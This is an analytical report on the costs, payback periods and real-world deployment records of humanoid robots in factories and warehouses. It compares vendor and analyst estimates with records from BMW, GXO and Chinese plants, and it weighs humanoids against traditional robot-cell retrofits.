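Deloitte's *The world of humanoids*, written for warehouse operators, gives the longest payback estimate. It estimates that a first fleet of five robots costs $800,000 to $2 million and takes six years to break even, while each robot added later pays back in two. If every robot saves the same amount, about two thirds of the first fleet's cost must be one-off spending. An extra robot would then cost roughly $53,000 to $133,000, consistent with William Blair's figure of $100,000. Six years is longer than the five-year life in the worked example above, so a firm that stopped at five robots could lose money.

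Deloitte estimates that today's humanoids are 30 to 50 per cent as productive as human workers. For 2030 it expects a price of about $35,000 and payback in as little as seven months. Payback in seven months would require each robot to save about $60,000 a year after running costs.

The market research firm IDTechEx (2026) estimates a much shorter payback in *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Its model gives about six months in 2026 for a robot in heavy use and 15 months for one in medium use. It projects that operating cost will fall below $5 an hour, but not until around 2030 and only in heavy use. The release does not define heavy use in hours or give the robot's pace.

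IDTechEx gives average prices of $114,700 in 2024 and $37,000 in 2030. If the price fell by the same percentage each year, it would be about $79,000 in 2026. To earn that back in six months, a robot must save $157,000 a year. If maintenance, technician time, energy and availability are as in the worked example and a worker costs $45 an hour, the robot would have to work three shifts at about 85 per cent of human pace, with no integration costs. At 40 per cent, the middle of Deloitte's range, payback would take about a year and a half. IDTechEx warns that an hour of robot time is not equivalent to an hour of human labour.

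The worker in this comparison may also cost less than $45 an hour, a figure based on average manufacturing pay. Team assemblers, whose work is closest to loading a fixture, earn a median of $22.19 an hour, according to the website Live in the Future, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With benefits at the same third of total compensation, an assembler costs about $33 an hour. At that rate, the IDTechEx robot would have to work faster than a person on all three shifts to pay for itself in six months.

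In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also estimate a payback time of less than six months, for a $100,000 robot that earns $250,000 a year. They deduct $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation. They wanted to estimate how fast a robot workforce could grow if its owners reinvested the earnings, after AI had made robots at least as capable as people. The calculation therefore combines a future robot's abilities with a present robot's price.

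The result depends mainly on the robot's assumed hours and pace. The robot works five times an employee's hours, or about 8,750 a year. Cutting that to three times the employee's hours lengthens payback to about ten months. If the robot also works at 40 per cent of human pace, payback takes almost three years. On one shift at that pace, it does $20,000 worth of work a year and costs $25,000 to run, so it never pays back. Doubling the price to $200,000, with the original hours and pace, lengthens payback only to eleven months. The $50,000 salary is a cautious input because it leaves out benefits. If a worker cost $90,000 a year, the robot on three shifts at 40 per cent pace would pay back in a little over a year.

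### Estimates of hourly cost

Roland Berger gives the lowest hourly figure, about $2, based on a projected 2035 price of $20,000 to $30,000 that includes the cost of training the robot. William Blair expects the same price once makers reach large volumes, but an operating cost of just under $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that a robot at $5 an hour could match two workers at $25 an hour each, according to Investing.com's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans* (2025). That is far more than Deloitte's figure of 30 to 50 per cent of one worker's output, though the bank may have counted more than one shift.

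| Estimate | Price per robot | Life | Hours a year | Pace against a worker | Supervision | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above (invented) | $150,000 installed | 5 years | 6,000 scheduled | 60% | $27,000 a year | Included | $28 per human-equivalent hour; payback 1.6 years |
| Deloitte, first five robots | $160,000–400,000, all spending | Not given | Not given | 30–50% | Not given | Apparently included | Payback 6 years |
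| Deloitte, 2030 | About $35,000 | Not given | Not given | Higher than today | Not given | Apparently left out | Payback 7 months |
| IDTechEx, 2026 | About $79,000 (interpolated) | Not given | "High utilization" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Payback about 6 months |
| IDTechEx, 2030 | About $37,000 | Not given | "High utilization" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Under $5 an hour |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | $100,000 | Not given | About 8,750 | At least 100% | None | None | Payback under 6 months |
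| William Blair, early 2030s | $20,000–30,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Under $10 an hour |
| Roland Berger, 2035 | $20,000–30,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Training only | About $2 an hour |

Three changes to the worked example produce Roland Berger's figure. Cutting the installed cost from $150,000 to $25,000 lowers the cost per human-equivalent hour from $28 to $13. Raising the pace from 60 to 100 per cent lowers it to just under $8, and leaving out technicians and energy lowers it to $1.80. Roland Berger may have used different inputs, but a result near $2 requires assuming many hours, a good pace and almost no supervision.

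In the worked example, technician time and energy cost nearly $6 for every hour the robot runs, and that cost would remain even if the robot were free. The technician figure is invented, and one technician may eventually look after dozens of robots. Until then, cheaper hardware will lower the total hourly cost by less than the price forecasts suggest.

Assumed operating hours explain much of the remaining spread. The consultancy Bain expects humanoids to be active for 24 hours a day, like fixed robots. Current models run for two to eight hours on a charge, according to Roland Berger, and fast charging shortens the battery's life. Roland Berger also found that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. This is hard to reconcile with the think tank RethinkX's view that operating costs will be very low from the start and fall towards zero. The robotics newsletter General Robots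 assumes a working life of only three years. At $60,000, a price it calls a low guess, a robot would therefore cost $20,000 a year before servicing.

All these firms stand to gain from interest in humanoids. Deloitte and Roland Berger sell advice to companies that are considering them, and both urge clients to start now. IDTechEx sells the full version of its forecast. Morgan Stanley made its estimate in a note on the shares of Tesla, which is developing a humanoid. Goldman Sachs (2024) discloses in its forecast of the humanoid market that it "may have a conflict of interest" that could affect the report's objectivity. Roland Berger nonetheless concedes that the simplest early uses are often justified as technology partnerships rather than by a business case.

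### How fast prices might fall

The cost of making a humanoid robot fell by 40 per cent in about a year, from $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000. Goldman Sachs had forecast a decline of 15 to 20 per cent a year. The bank attributes the drop to cheaper components, more suppliers and better designs.

Todd reports in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that solar energy became about 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of production, and that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. The market research firm IDC (2026) counted over 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and forecasts more than 510,000 for 2030. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026 and then grow steadily to IDC's figure, the total number ever made will double about four times between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If the price fell 20 per cent with each doubling, a $100,000 robot would cost about $41,000,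 close to IDTechEx's $37,000.

Reaching the $20,000 to $30,000 price used in the lowest hourly estimates would take about two more doublings of cumulative production, or between four and five million robots in all. The result is sensitive to how much the cost falls with each doubling. After four doublings, the robot would still cost $81,000 if the cost fell by 5 per cent each time, and $13,000 if it fell by 40 per cent.

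### Shipment forecasts and the buyers so far

Recent forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been about right or too low. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. Goldman Sachs forecast 51,000 worldwide for the year, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"*. Three counts for the first half of 2026 fit that pace. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000, as reported by Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid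 robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The gap is so wide that the committee probably counted different machines or deliveries.

Few of these robots went to factories. IDC found that more than 85 per cent of the 2025 deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Wang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot production surges*, written for the research firm Interact Analysis, that only around 10 per cent of the more than 20,000 humanoids made that year went into real-world applications. Counterpoint estimates that manufacturing took 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 2,900 robots worldwide, a larger share than before. Logistics took 5 per cent.

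Interact Analysis attributes demand for humanoid robots to small deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships rather than labour savings, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*. Morgan Stanley told Fortune (2026) that many of the orders placed in China in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), came from state-owned enterprises.

In its first forecast, made before 2024, Goldman Sachs expected humanoids to become economically viable in factories between 2025 and 2028, a period with two years left. Forecasts of 2035 revenue vary fiftyfold, too widely to give a plant manager much help in estimating next year's price. Interact Analysis expects $15 billion, Goldman Sachs $38 billion, and Roland Berger $300 billion in its baseline and $750 billion in its optimistic case.

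Most of the evidence on employers concerns labour shortages rather than planned purchases. Roland Berger cites surveys in which about 45 per cent of German manufacturers lack people to fill their vacancies, and 57 per cent of metalworking firms have operational difficulties because of staff shortages. An employer with a vacancy may still prefer to install a fixed arm, use overtime or take fewer orders. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* sets four conditions for large-scale use: safe operation without fences, sustained uptime, greater dexterity and far lower cost. McKinsey expects full-scale deployment to be years away.

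Early buyers may not pay the full price either. Roland Berger advises plants to let makers train robots on their sites in return for a discount, and advises makers to run pilots of ten to fifty robots that prioritise collecting varied data over productivity. A payback period from such a deal will be a poor forecast for later customers who pay full price.

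## Records from factories and warehouses that use humanoids

A cost model requires figures for a robot's working hours and hourly output, and only plants that use the robot can supply them. Companies have published a few totals from such plants, but hardly any hourly rates.

### Figure 02 at Spartanburg

The most detailed record comes from the loading station at BMW's Spartanburg plant. Figure reports that in 2025 its Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 X3 cars. BMW Group gives the same totals. The robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, doing a job that a person normally does, according to Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*.

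That is 72 parts an hour, or about 24 loads of three parts, so each load took 150 seconds on average. The required 84-second cycle, repeated without a break, would give about 43 loads an hour, so the robot delivered roughly 56 per cent of that.

Neither company has explained the gap. The 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, which would take 700 hours at 84 seconds each, leaving 550 hours of waiting, stoppages or slow work. The robot may have been slow, since 84 seconds was the requirement and Figure does not give the robot's actual time. Figure estimates that it walked more than 200 miles in all, or about 11 metres per load, whereas a fixed arm beside the fixture would not have to walk. Alternatively, the line may have stopped often, or needed parts less often than every 84 seconds. There was about one load for each car, so the robot may have had to wait for the next car, in which case a worker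 would have loaded no faster.

The gap may also come from how Figure counted hours. Its "runtime" could include tests, standby, or periods when two robots were switched on at once. These explanations lead to very different results in a cost model, because the robot's effective pace was 100 per cent if the line set the pace and well below that if the robot did.

The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. BMW Group says the pilot lasted ten months, which contain more than 210 weekdays, and Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months. Preparation probably explains part of the difference. Fortune reported in April 2025, citing BMW spokesman Steve Wilson, that until some time in March a Figure robot at the plant had worked only outside production hours, practising how to pick up and place parts. In February Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had written that a "fleet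 of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. By April a single robot was doing the same limited pick-and-place task in live production. A Figure video showed a second robot standing idle nearby, and BMW would not tell Fortune whether the two took turns.

Fortune's report doesn't contradict the later totals, which BMW Group has confirmed. But it shows that Figure publicly described more work than its robots were doing at the time, so plant managers have reason to read other announcements cautiously.

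The pilot ran one ten-hour shift on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so it provides no evidence about nights or weekends. On that schedule, the robot in the worked example above would cost about $53 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $45 for the worker.

Figure has published its quality targets but not its results. A robot that just met the target of 99 per cent correct placement would have misloaded about 300 of the 30,000 loads. Figure also aimed for no shifts in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. It says it logged every intervention, so it presumably knows how many there were.

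BMW Group says the robot moved from the laboratory to production faster than expected, and that it chose the body shop because that area was already highly automated, with staff who were used to new machines and automatic carts that bring material to the line. A plant without these advantages would probably need longer.

### Figure 03 and AEON in 2026

Figure retired the whole Figure 02 generation after the pilot, and BMW has moved on to a different task with its successor, Figure 03. Boeriu (2026), in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*, dates the announcement to June. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes the new task as sequencing: the robot picks unsorted parts from large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. An automatic vehicle then takes the trolley to the line.

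Sequencing requires better vision and dexterity from a robot than loading the same three panels all day. Delays probably matter less, because a full trolley gives the line a small reserve of parts. BMW's announcement has no figures for robots, hours or output.

BMW is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the sensor and software company Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant. It planned to use the robot for work on high-voltage battery assembly and on the manufacture of components such as exterior parts. BMW assessed AEON first on paper and then in the laboratory, and ran a short test in the plant in December 2025. It scheduled another test for April 2026 and the pilot itself for that summer. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) and Hexagon's robotics president, Arnaud Robert, discuss how to get from pilots to a thousand robots in one factory. Deployment on that scale is still a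 plan, and neither company has supplied an output figure from Leipzig.

### Digit in warehouses and factories

Agility's two-legged Digit has the longest commercial history of any humanoid. Its best-known site is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by GXO, a company that operates warehouses for other firms. Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. GXO ran a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). GXO rents the robots, and Agility manages them through its cloud software (Koetsier, *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, 2026).

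GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the site. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that neither GXO nor Agility has said how many hours this took. Agility's slides show three robots there. GXO was still using the 100,000 figure in October 2026, although Deploid lists a November 2025 headline about the 100,000th tote.

There were about 370 weekdays between June 2024 and November 2025, so Digit moved roughly 270 totes per weekday. If the site ran one eight-hour shift, that is one tote every 107 seconds for all the robots together. The robots may not have worked every day, and the mobile robots may not have delivered more totes than that, so the estimate describes the site's output rather than Digit's top speed. It is still a small amount of work, since a person who moved one tote every 20 seconds would finish 270 in an hour and a half.

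Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot built only to unload boxes from trailers and containers, shows what a mature fleet can do. The fleet has handled 50 million boxes and now handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). It moves more boxes in a day than Digit moved at Flowery Branch in 17 months, but it is spread over many sites and does a different job, so the two can be compared only on scale.

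There is less evidence from factories. Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts, has used Digit for eight-hour daily shifts at its plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, according to *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* from the market-research blog New Market Pitch. Nexithon Technologies found that Schaeffler has said twice that three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides show eight. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm contracted for seven after a pilot, and three of them were being brought into service, according to press reports in April. Amazon has completed several pilots. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was still an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said the company looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next model was out.

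Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours in total, and about 98 per cent accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. That is about two failures in a hundred, twice the rate that David Brandt of Universal Robots considers unfit to deploy. The accuracy figure also excludes any time when the robot was stopped.

Agility's accounts, which it had to file to list its shares, offer a check on these claims. The company listed in November 2026 by merging with a shell company. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives its 2025 sales as $1.8 million. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), a venture investor's reading of the filing, shows that most of that was robots sold outright, and that nearly two thirds came from related parties such as investors. All rental income was part of a line worth $213,349. For the first half of 2026, Nexithon Technologies reports total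 revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales. At the $8,500 a month Agility charges for its newest model, that revenue would cover the rent of three or four robots for the half-year. Customers may have been paying much less than the full rent for older machines, or nothing at all during trials. Either way, customers paid full price for few of the 65,000 hours.

### Orders and plans

Some agreements cover much larger numbers of humanoids but have yet to put any to work. In November 2026 GXO signed a letter of intent with Apptronik, a Texas company, for up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), joint trials in live warehouses are to begin in 2027, and each use must meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. The first deployment, in North America, would follow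 late that year.

Apollo reached 96 per cent of human pace in tests of kitting, which means gathering the items for one order or job into a set, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). That is the highest share reported for a humanoid in GXO's trials. Apptronik and GXO have also evaluated more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, where conditions are easier to control than in a warehouse. GXO employs about 150,000 people, so the thousand humanoids it plans to bring in would equal less than 1 per cent of its workforce.

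GXO is also hedging. It rents robots from a third maker, Reflex Robotics, and will add Digit at two more sites, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). Those sites will start with the current Digit 4 in early 2027, and GXO plans to switch to Digit 5 later (EconoTimes, 2026, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*).

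Agility advertises more than $300 million of "committed" orders for Digit 5. These orders are a single three-year contract to rent 1,000 robots to a related party. The contract depends on milestones and product features that Agility still has to deliver, and the customer receives rights to buy Agility's shares as the robots go into service. By November Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots. Its illustrative schedule has about 800 at work in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

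Tesla makes the Optimus humanoid and is its own first customer. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that in October the company was starting an Optimus production line at Fremont, California, and that Musk said customer shipments could begin in 2027. Neither statement included a count of parts or hours from a Tesla plant. Hyundai's plans for Atlas start in 2028.

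### Chinese plants

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, and several use them in their own or their customers' factories. UBTech, which sells the Walker S series to industry, said early in 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. It hoped to reach 80 per cent by 2027. A supplier has little reason to understate its product's performance, so this is one of the more credible figures for pace. Deloitte gives the same estimate for today's humanoids.

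In September UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou that can build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). News stories sometimes quote such capacity figures as if the robots were already at work.

Xiaomi reported in March 2026 that its robots had worked for three hours in its car factory, fitting nuts within the line's 76-second cycle with a success rate of about 90 per cent. Three hours is about 140 cycles, so roughly 14 needed correcting. The battery maker CATL claimed better results in December 2025, saying that humanoids on a battery-pack line plugged in test connectors with more than 99 per cent success, matched a skilled worker's pace and handled three times a worker's daily load. The tripled load would fit a robot working at human pace over three shifts. The figures come from CATL, which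 uses the robots itself, and it did not report the number of interventions.

Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. The robot also cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Nexithon calls the maker PIABOT, but AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker by shipments, sells a robot with the same model name, so this may well be an AgiBot trial. One error-free shift is encouraging, but a robot that fails on average once in 2,000 tasks would complete a shift that long without an error about a third of the time.

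Estimates of the share of humanoids going to factories differ widely. Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand, while Counterpoint Research puts them at 13 per cent of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026. The estimates may differ because Fang's covers only China and describes demand, and some factory buyers may be collecting training data. Makers shipped another 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to Counterpoint figures on HumanoidMegaHub. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, thinks that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 actually work.

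### Uptime, charging and supervision

| Record | Robots | Hours | Output | Human interventions | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg, 2025 | One at a time | About 1,250 | Over 90,000 parts | Target of zero; count unpublished | Figure, BMW Group |
| Digit, GXO Flowery Branch, from 2024 | Three | Unpublished | Over 100,000 totes | Unpublished | GXO, Agility |
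| Digit, Schaeffler's US plants, from 2025 | Three or eight | Eight a day at Cheraw | Unpublished | Unpublished | Schaeffler, Agility |
| G2 trial, seat-belt parts | Unpublished | Eight | 2,283 tasks | No errors reported | Nexithon Technologies |
| Figure 03, package sorting at Figure's offices, 2026 | Three | 200 | Nearly 250,000 packages | None reported | Figure |

Only the last of these records covers work around the clock. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that in May 2026 Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages onto a conveyor at its headquarters in San Jose, California. The company planned to run for eight hours but continued for 200. Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* reports that the robots sorted nearly 250,000 packages with no hardware failure. In a ten-hour race, a human intern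 sorted 12,924 packages and the robots sorted 12,732, according to My AI News' *Figure AI Humanoid Robot Narrowly Loses to Human Intern* (2026).

On this task, three robots taking turns at one position sorted an average of 1,250 packages an hour, within 2 per cent of one person's rate. A firm that wanted the same result would have to buy three robots per position. At the prices in the worked example, three robots sharing a position over three weekday shifts would cost about $33 per human-equivalent hour. The example's single robot costs $28, although it works at only 60 per cent of human pace. Live in the Future calculates that the three robots undercut human workers by 34 per cent on runs of several days. At $33 an hour against $45 for a person, the saving is 27 per cent. The robots would therefore still cost less than people if they kept up this pace on a customer's site, where packages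 can be damaged, oddly shaped or late.

Outside experts thought the package-sorting task in Figure's demo was narrow and saw pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary of Business Insider's coverage by Goargula AI News (2026). Figure's "zero failures" therefore seems to mean that no robot broke down, not that the robots sorted every package correctly. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* attributes the claim of no downtime to Figure.

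Factories and warehouses need spare robots mainly because the robots' batteries run down. Agility Robotics announced a Digit battery in 2025 that lasts up to four hours. Sacra estimates that Digit runs for two to three hours of heavy use, or up to eight hours of lighter work, before walking to a charging dock. Agility's claims for total working time vary. GeekWire reports up to 20 hours a day, while The Robot Report gives 16 for Digit 4 and about 22 for Digit 5. A robot that works 16 hours in 24 is available 67 per cent of the time, before any breakdowns. In the worked example, that would raise the three-shift cost from $28 to $35.

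Digit's actual hours are far below these limits. New Market Pitch estimates that about 75 Digits exist, with a range of 40 to 150. Even 40 robots working 16 hours a day would reach 65,000 hours in about three and a half months, but Agility has needed years. The fleet estimate is rough, and many of the robots may have arrived recently or sat in a laboratory. Still, the total fits occasional or single-shift use much better than continuous work. Part of the shortfall may be because some customers run only one shift.

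Figure 03 charges wirelessly, which BMW presents in its announcement as a way to raise availability. A robot could recharge at its station if its work cycle includes pauses.

Hardware faults are harder to schedule than charging. At Spartanburg, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. It fits three degrees of freedom into a small space and gets hot, and a circuit board inside it passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and its moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the computer. Figure calls the failures minimal but gives no number. Roland Berger's finding that robot hands have a short life suggests they are a weak point elsewhere too. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, thinks businesses need better robot hands more than athletic humanoids (Brady, 2026, *GXO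 CEO*).

The robots may also go out of date before they wear out. Figure retired its second generation after one 11-month deployment. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, which is mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million in 2025, leaving $15.9 million on its books. Sankar interprets this as older Digits leaving service before the five years that Agility's forecasts assume. If the robot in the worked example lasted two years instead of five, it would cost about $43 per human-equivalent hour on three shifts, barely less than the worker. Under a rental contract, the maker bears the loss when a robot is retired early.

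Nobody has published how many robots one person can look after. The worked example allows $9,000 a shift for supervision, a tenth of the cost of a worker at $45 an hour, which assumes one person for every ten robots. If each person could supervise only two, the humanoid's cost on three shifts would rise from $28 to $63. The humanoid costs less than the $45 worker only if one person covers at least three or four robots, and those people have to work nights when the robots do.

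Remote operation would hide a labour cost, because a remotely steered robot still needs a worker for every hour it runs. *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (IEEE RAS, 2026) reports that many viewers of Figure's livestream suspected that people were steering the robots from elsewhere. Figure says the work was autonomous, and there is no evidence that it was not. A firm using remotely steered robots might save the night-shift premium by hiring an operator in another time zone, but the job would move there rather than disappear.

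### Cost, comparisons and failures

Vendors' records seldom include cost. BMW Group says the Spartanburg pilot showed "measurable added value" but does not quantify it. Agility's filing is the exception because it lists prices. A customer can rent Digit 5 for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or buy it for about $200,000 plus a $20,000 fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The one completed sale that Sankar found in the filing was for five robots at $210,000 each. These prices are about twice William Blair's estimate.

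At the price Agility charges a buyer, the robot in the worked example would cost about $41 per human-equivalent hour on three shifts and $56 on two. Sankar compares Digit's rent with American warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour and finds that the robot breaks even at roughly 330 operating hours a month, or two shifts. This assumes that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person. At 60 per cent of human pace, it would need 550 hours a month to break even, more than the 500 in three weekday shifts. Kelleher has told investors that GXO has no clear return on its humanoids yet but expects one in a couple of years.

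There is no comparison with a work cell. A fair test at Spartanburg would have measured a cell's cost, output and stoppages as well as the humanoid's. A pilot that runs only the humanoid can show that it is able to do the job, which was worth knowing in 2025, but not that it was the best machine for it.

Failures are hard to learn about from published records, because companies choose what to publish. Pilots that end quietly leave no published totals, and Amazon has released no output figures from its Digit trials. Trials by the robot maker Figure show how much this selection can matter. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots succeeded 56 per cent of the time when the company counted every trial of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes and required the robot to finish the whole task. This rate doesn't predict performance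 in factories, because making beds in an unfamiliar house is much harder than sorting packages at headquarters, but it includes failures, which the factory records leave out.

The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reports that AgiBot proposed a standard measure of productive robot work at an event in October 2026. A maker's measure may favour its own robots, but any agreed count of good output per scheduled hour would be more useful to a plant manager than a running total of parts. GXO is better placed than any maker to produce such a count, since it will have Digit, Apollo and Reflex's robots in its warehouses at the same time and already knows how much its staff do in an hour.

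## What retrofits cost and how much of that humanoids avoid

No plant has published a cost comparison between a humanoid and a work cell doing the same job. Work cells on their own are much better documented, so we can go through what a retrofit includes and consider how much of it a humanoid would also need.

### What a retrofit includes

A firm that wants to automate a manual station usually hires an integrator, a company that designs and installs robot systems. The integrator's engineers lay out the cell and connect the robot's controller to the machines around it. A refitted loading station at Spartanburg, for example, would need a gripper, racks or feeders, and a fence.

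A new robot cell needs trials and adjustment before it works. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), in *The State of Industrial Robotics*, interviewed managers and engineers at nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. Long start-up periods came up in every interview. Later changes are expensive too. A maker of power tools and large appliances said that new parts often force a company to redesign the whole cell around a different gripper, and that a small change in the factory's lighting can stop a camera system from working.

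An installed cell costs roughly three to seven times as much as the robot inside it. The Robot Report summarises a Boston Consulting Group rule that puts the total at three times the robot's price, or four to five times if the job needs conveyors or other machinery. A $65,000 arm then becomes a project of $195,000 to $325,000. Firms told Berger, Sanneman and colleagues that the robot is about a quarter of the total cost (*Manufacturing in America*, 2020). A large robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot, which makes the total five to six times the robot's price. In *Time and Money*, a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman puts a small six-axis arm at $20,000 to $25,000 and its integration at four to six times that, or $100,000 to $175,000 in all.

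These are rules of thumb from people in the industry, and they aren't fully independent, since Sanneman worked on both MIT studies. The multiple also depends on the arm's price, because a fence costs the same around a cheap arm as around an expensive one.

Assembly Magazine estimates that a simple automated assembly system takes 12 to 14 weeks to design and build, and a complex one three or four times as long. The plant may change in the meantime. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which engineers had to alter a design because a pole now stood in the robot's path. An engineer at the integrator Acieta told Assembly Magazine that standard cells for common jobs, such as loading a machine tool, arrive in a few weeks instead of a few months.

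### Why small manufacturers have few robots

Between 2018 and 2020, Berger and colleagues visited 44 American manufacturers, 34 of them with fewer than 500 employees. They had read forecasts of a wave of robots and were surprised to find hardly any. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105 robots after Japanese companies bought it, and its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. In five years, the other small Ohio firms had bought one robot in total, the small Arizona firms three, and the small Massachusetts firms one.

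The main reason was that these firms make many different parts in small batches, and a robot pays for itself only on a long run of the same part. A supplier to Tesla said it would have bought a robot if it had known how much Tesla would go on ordering. The few firms that had robots used them for a single operation, and one in Arizona took almost seven years to work out which one. Some owners also feared that integrators would pass on the firm's methods to competitors. NIST, the American government's measurement and standards agency, warns small manufacturers that a robot project will also fail if nobody has time to work on it.

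Ben Armstrong of MIT estimated in 2022 that slightly less than 10 per cent of American manufacturers had industrial robots, according to MIT Sloan. *Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers*, a survey of 428 plants, gives a less bleak picture, in which robots are spreading from large car plants to small and medium-sized ones. Thirty-four firms in three states are too few to show how common robots are, but the owners gave specific reasons for not buying them, and most of those reasons concern integration.

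### Which costs remain with a humanoid

| Item in a retrofit | With a humanoid in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Smaller: no cell to design, but someone must map the site and set up the task |
| Fixtures and part feeding | Mostly avoided if the station already suits a person |
| Grippers | Remain, though one robot may be able to switch between several |
| Fence | Remains for now |
| Software links | Remain |
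| Trial runs | Remain, and can take months |
| Lost production | Smaller, because a worker can take over the station |
| Charging points and spare robots | New |

The largest saving is in fixtures and part feeding. Agility says its newest robot, Digit 5, fits shelves, aisles and workstations made for people, and that a site needs no rebuilding (凤凰网, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人*, 2026). But the same launch material describes grippers that customers swap to suit the task, and software that connects the robots to a plant's conveyors, mobile robots and warehouse systems, so a customer still has to choose the grippers and make the connections.

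A skilled engineer also used to need many months to develop a new robot application, according to written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, which said that modern AI can shorten this dramatically. Boston Dynamics promises that setting up a task with Atlas will take less than a day. At Spartanburg, though, Figure's robot spent weeks practising outside production hours before it joined the line.

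Agility charges a $20,000 deployment fee on a $200,000 robot, a tenth of the price, whereas integrating an arm costs two to six times the price of the arm. This comparison makes the humanoid look better than it is, because the robot is so expensive. The total of $220,000 is already within the range of $195,000 to $325,000 for the $65,000 arm, before the customer has paid for barriers, software links and trials. At 2026 prices, a firm that buys a Digit saves on integration but spends most or all of the saving on the robot. If the price fell to the $37,000 that IDTechEx projects for 2030, the humanoid would be far cheaper to install, and the remaining items in the table could cost more than the robot.

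### Falling robots and the emergency stop

When someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed arm, the controller cuts the power and brakes lock the joints in place. A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so it falls when it loses power. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, and if it fell it could hit anyone in an area of about ten square metres around it.

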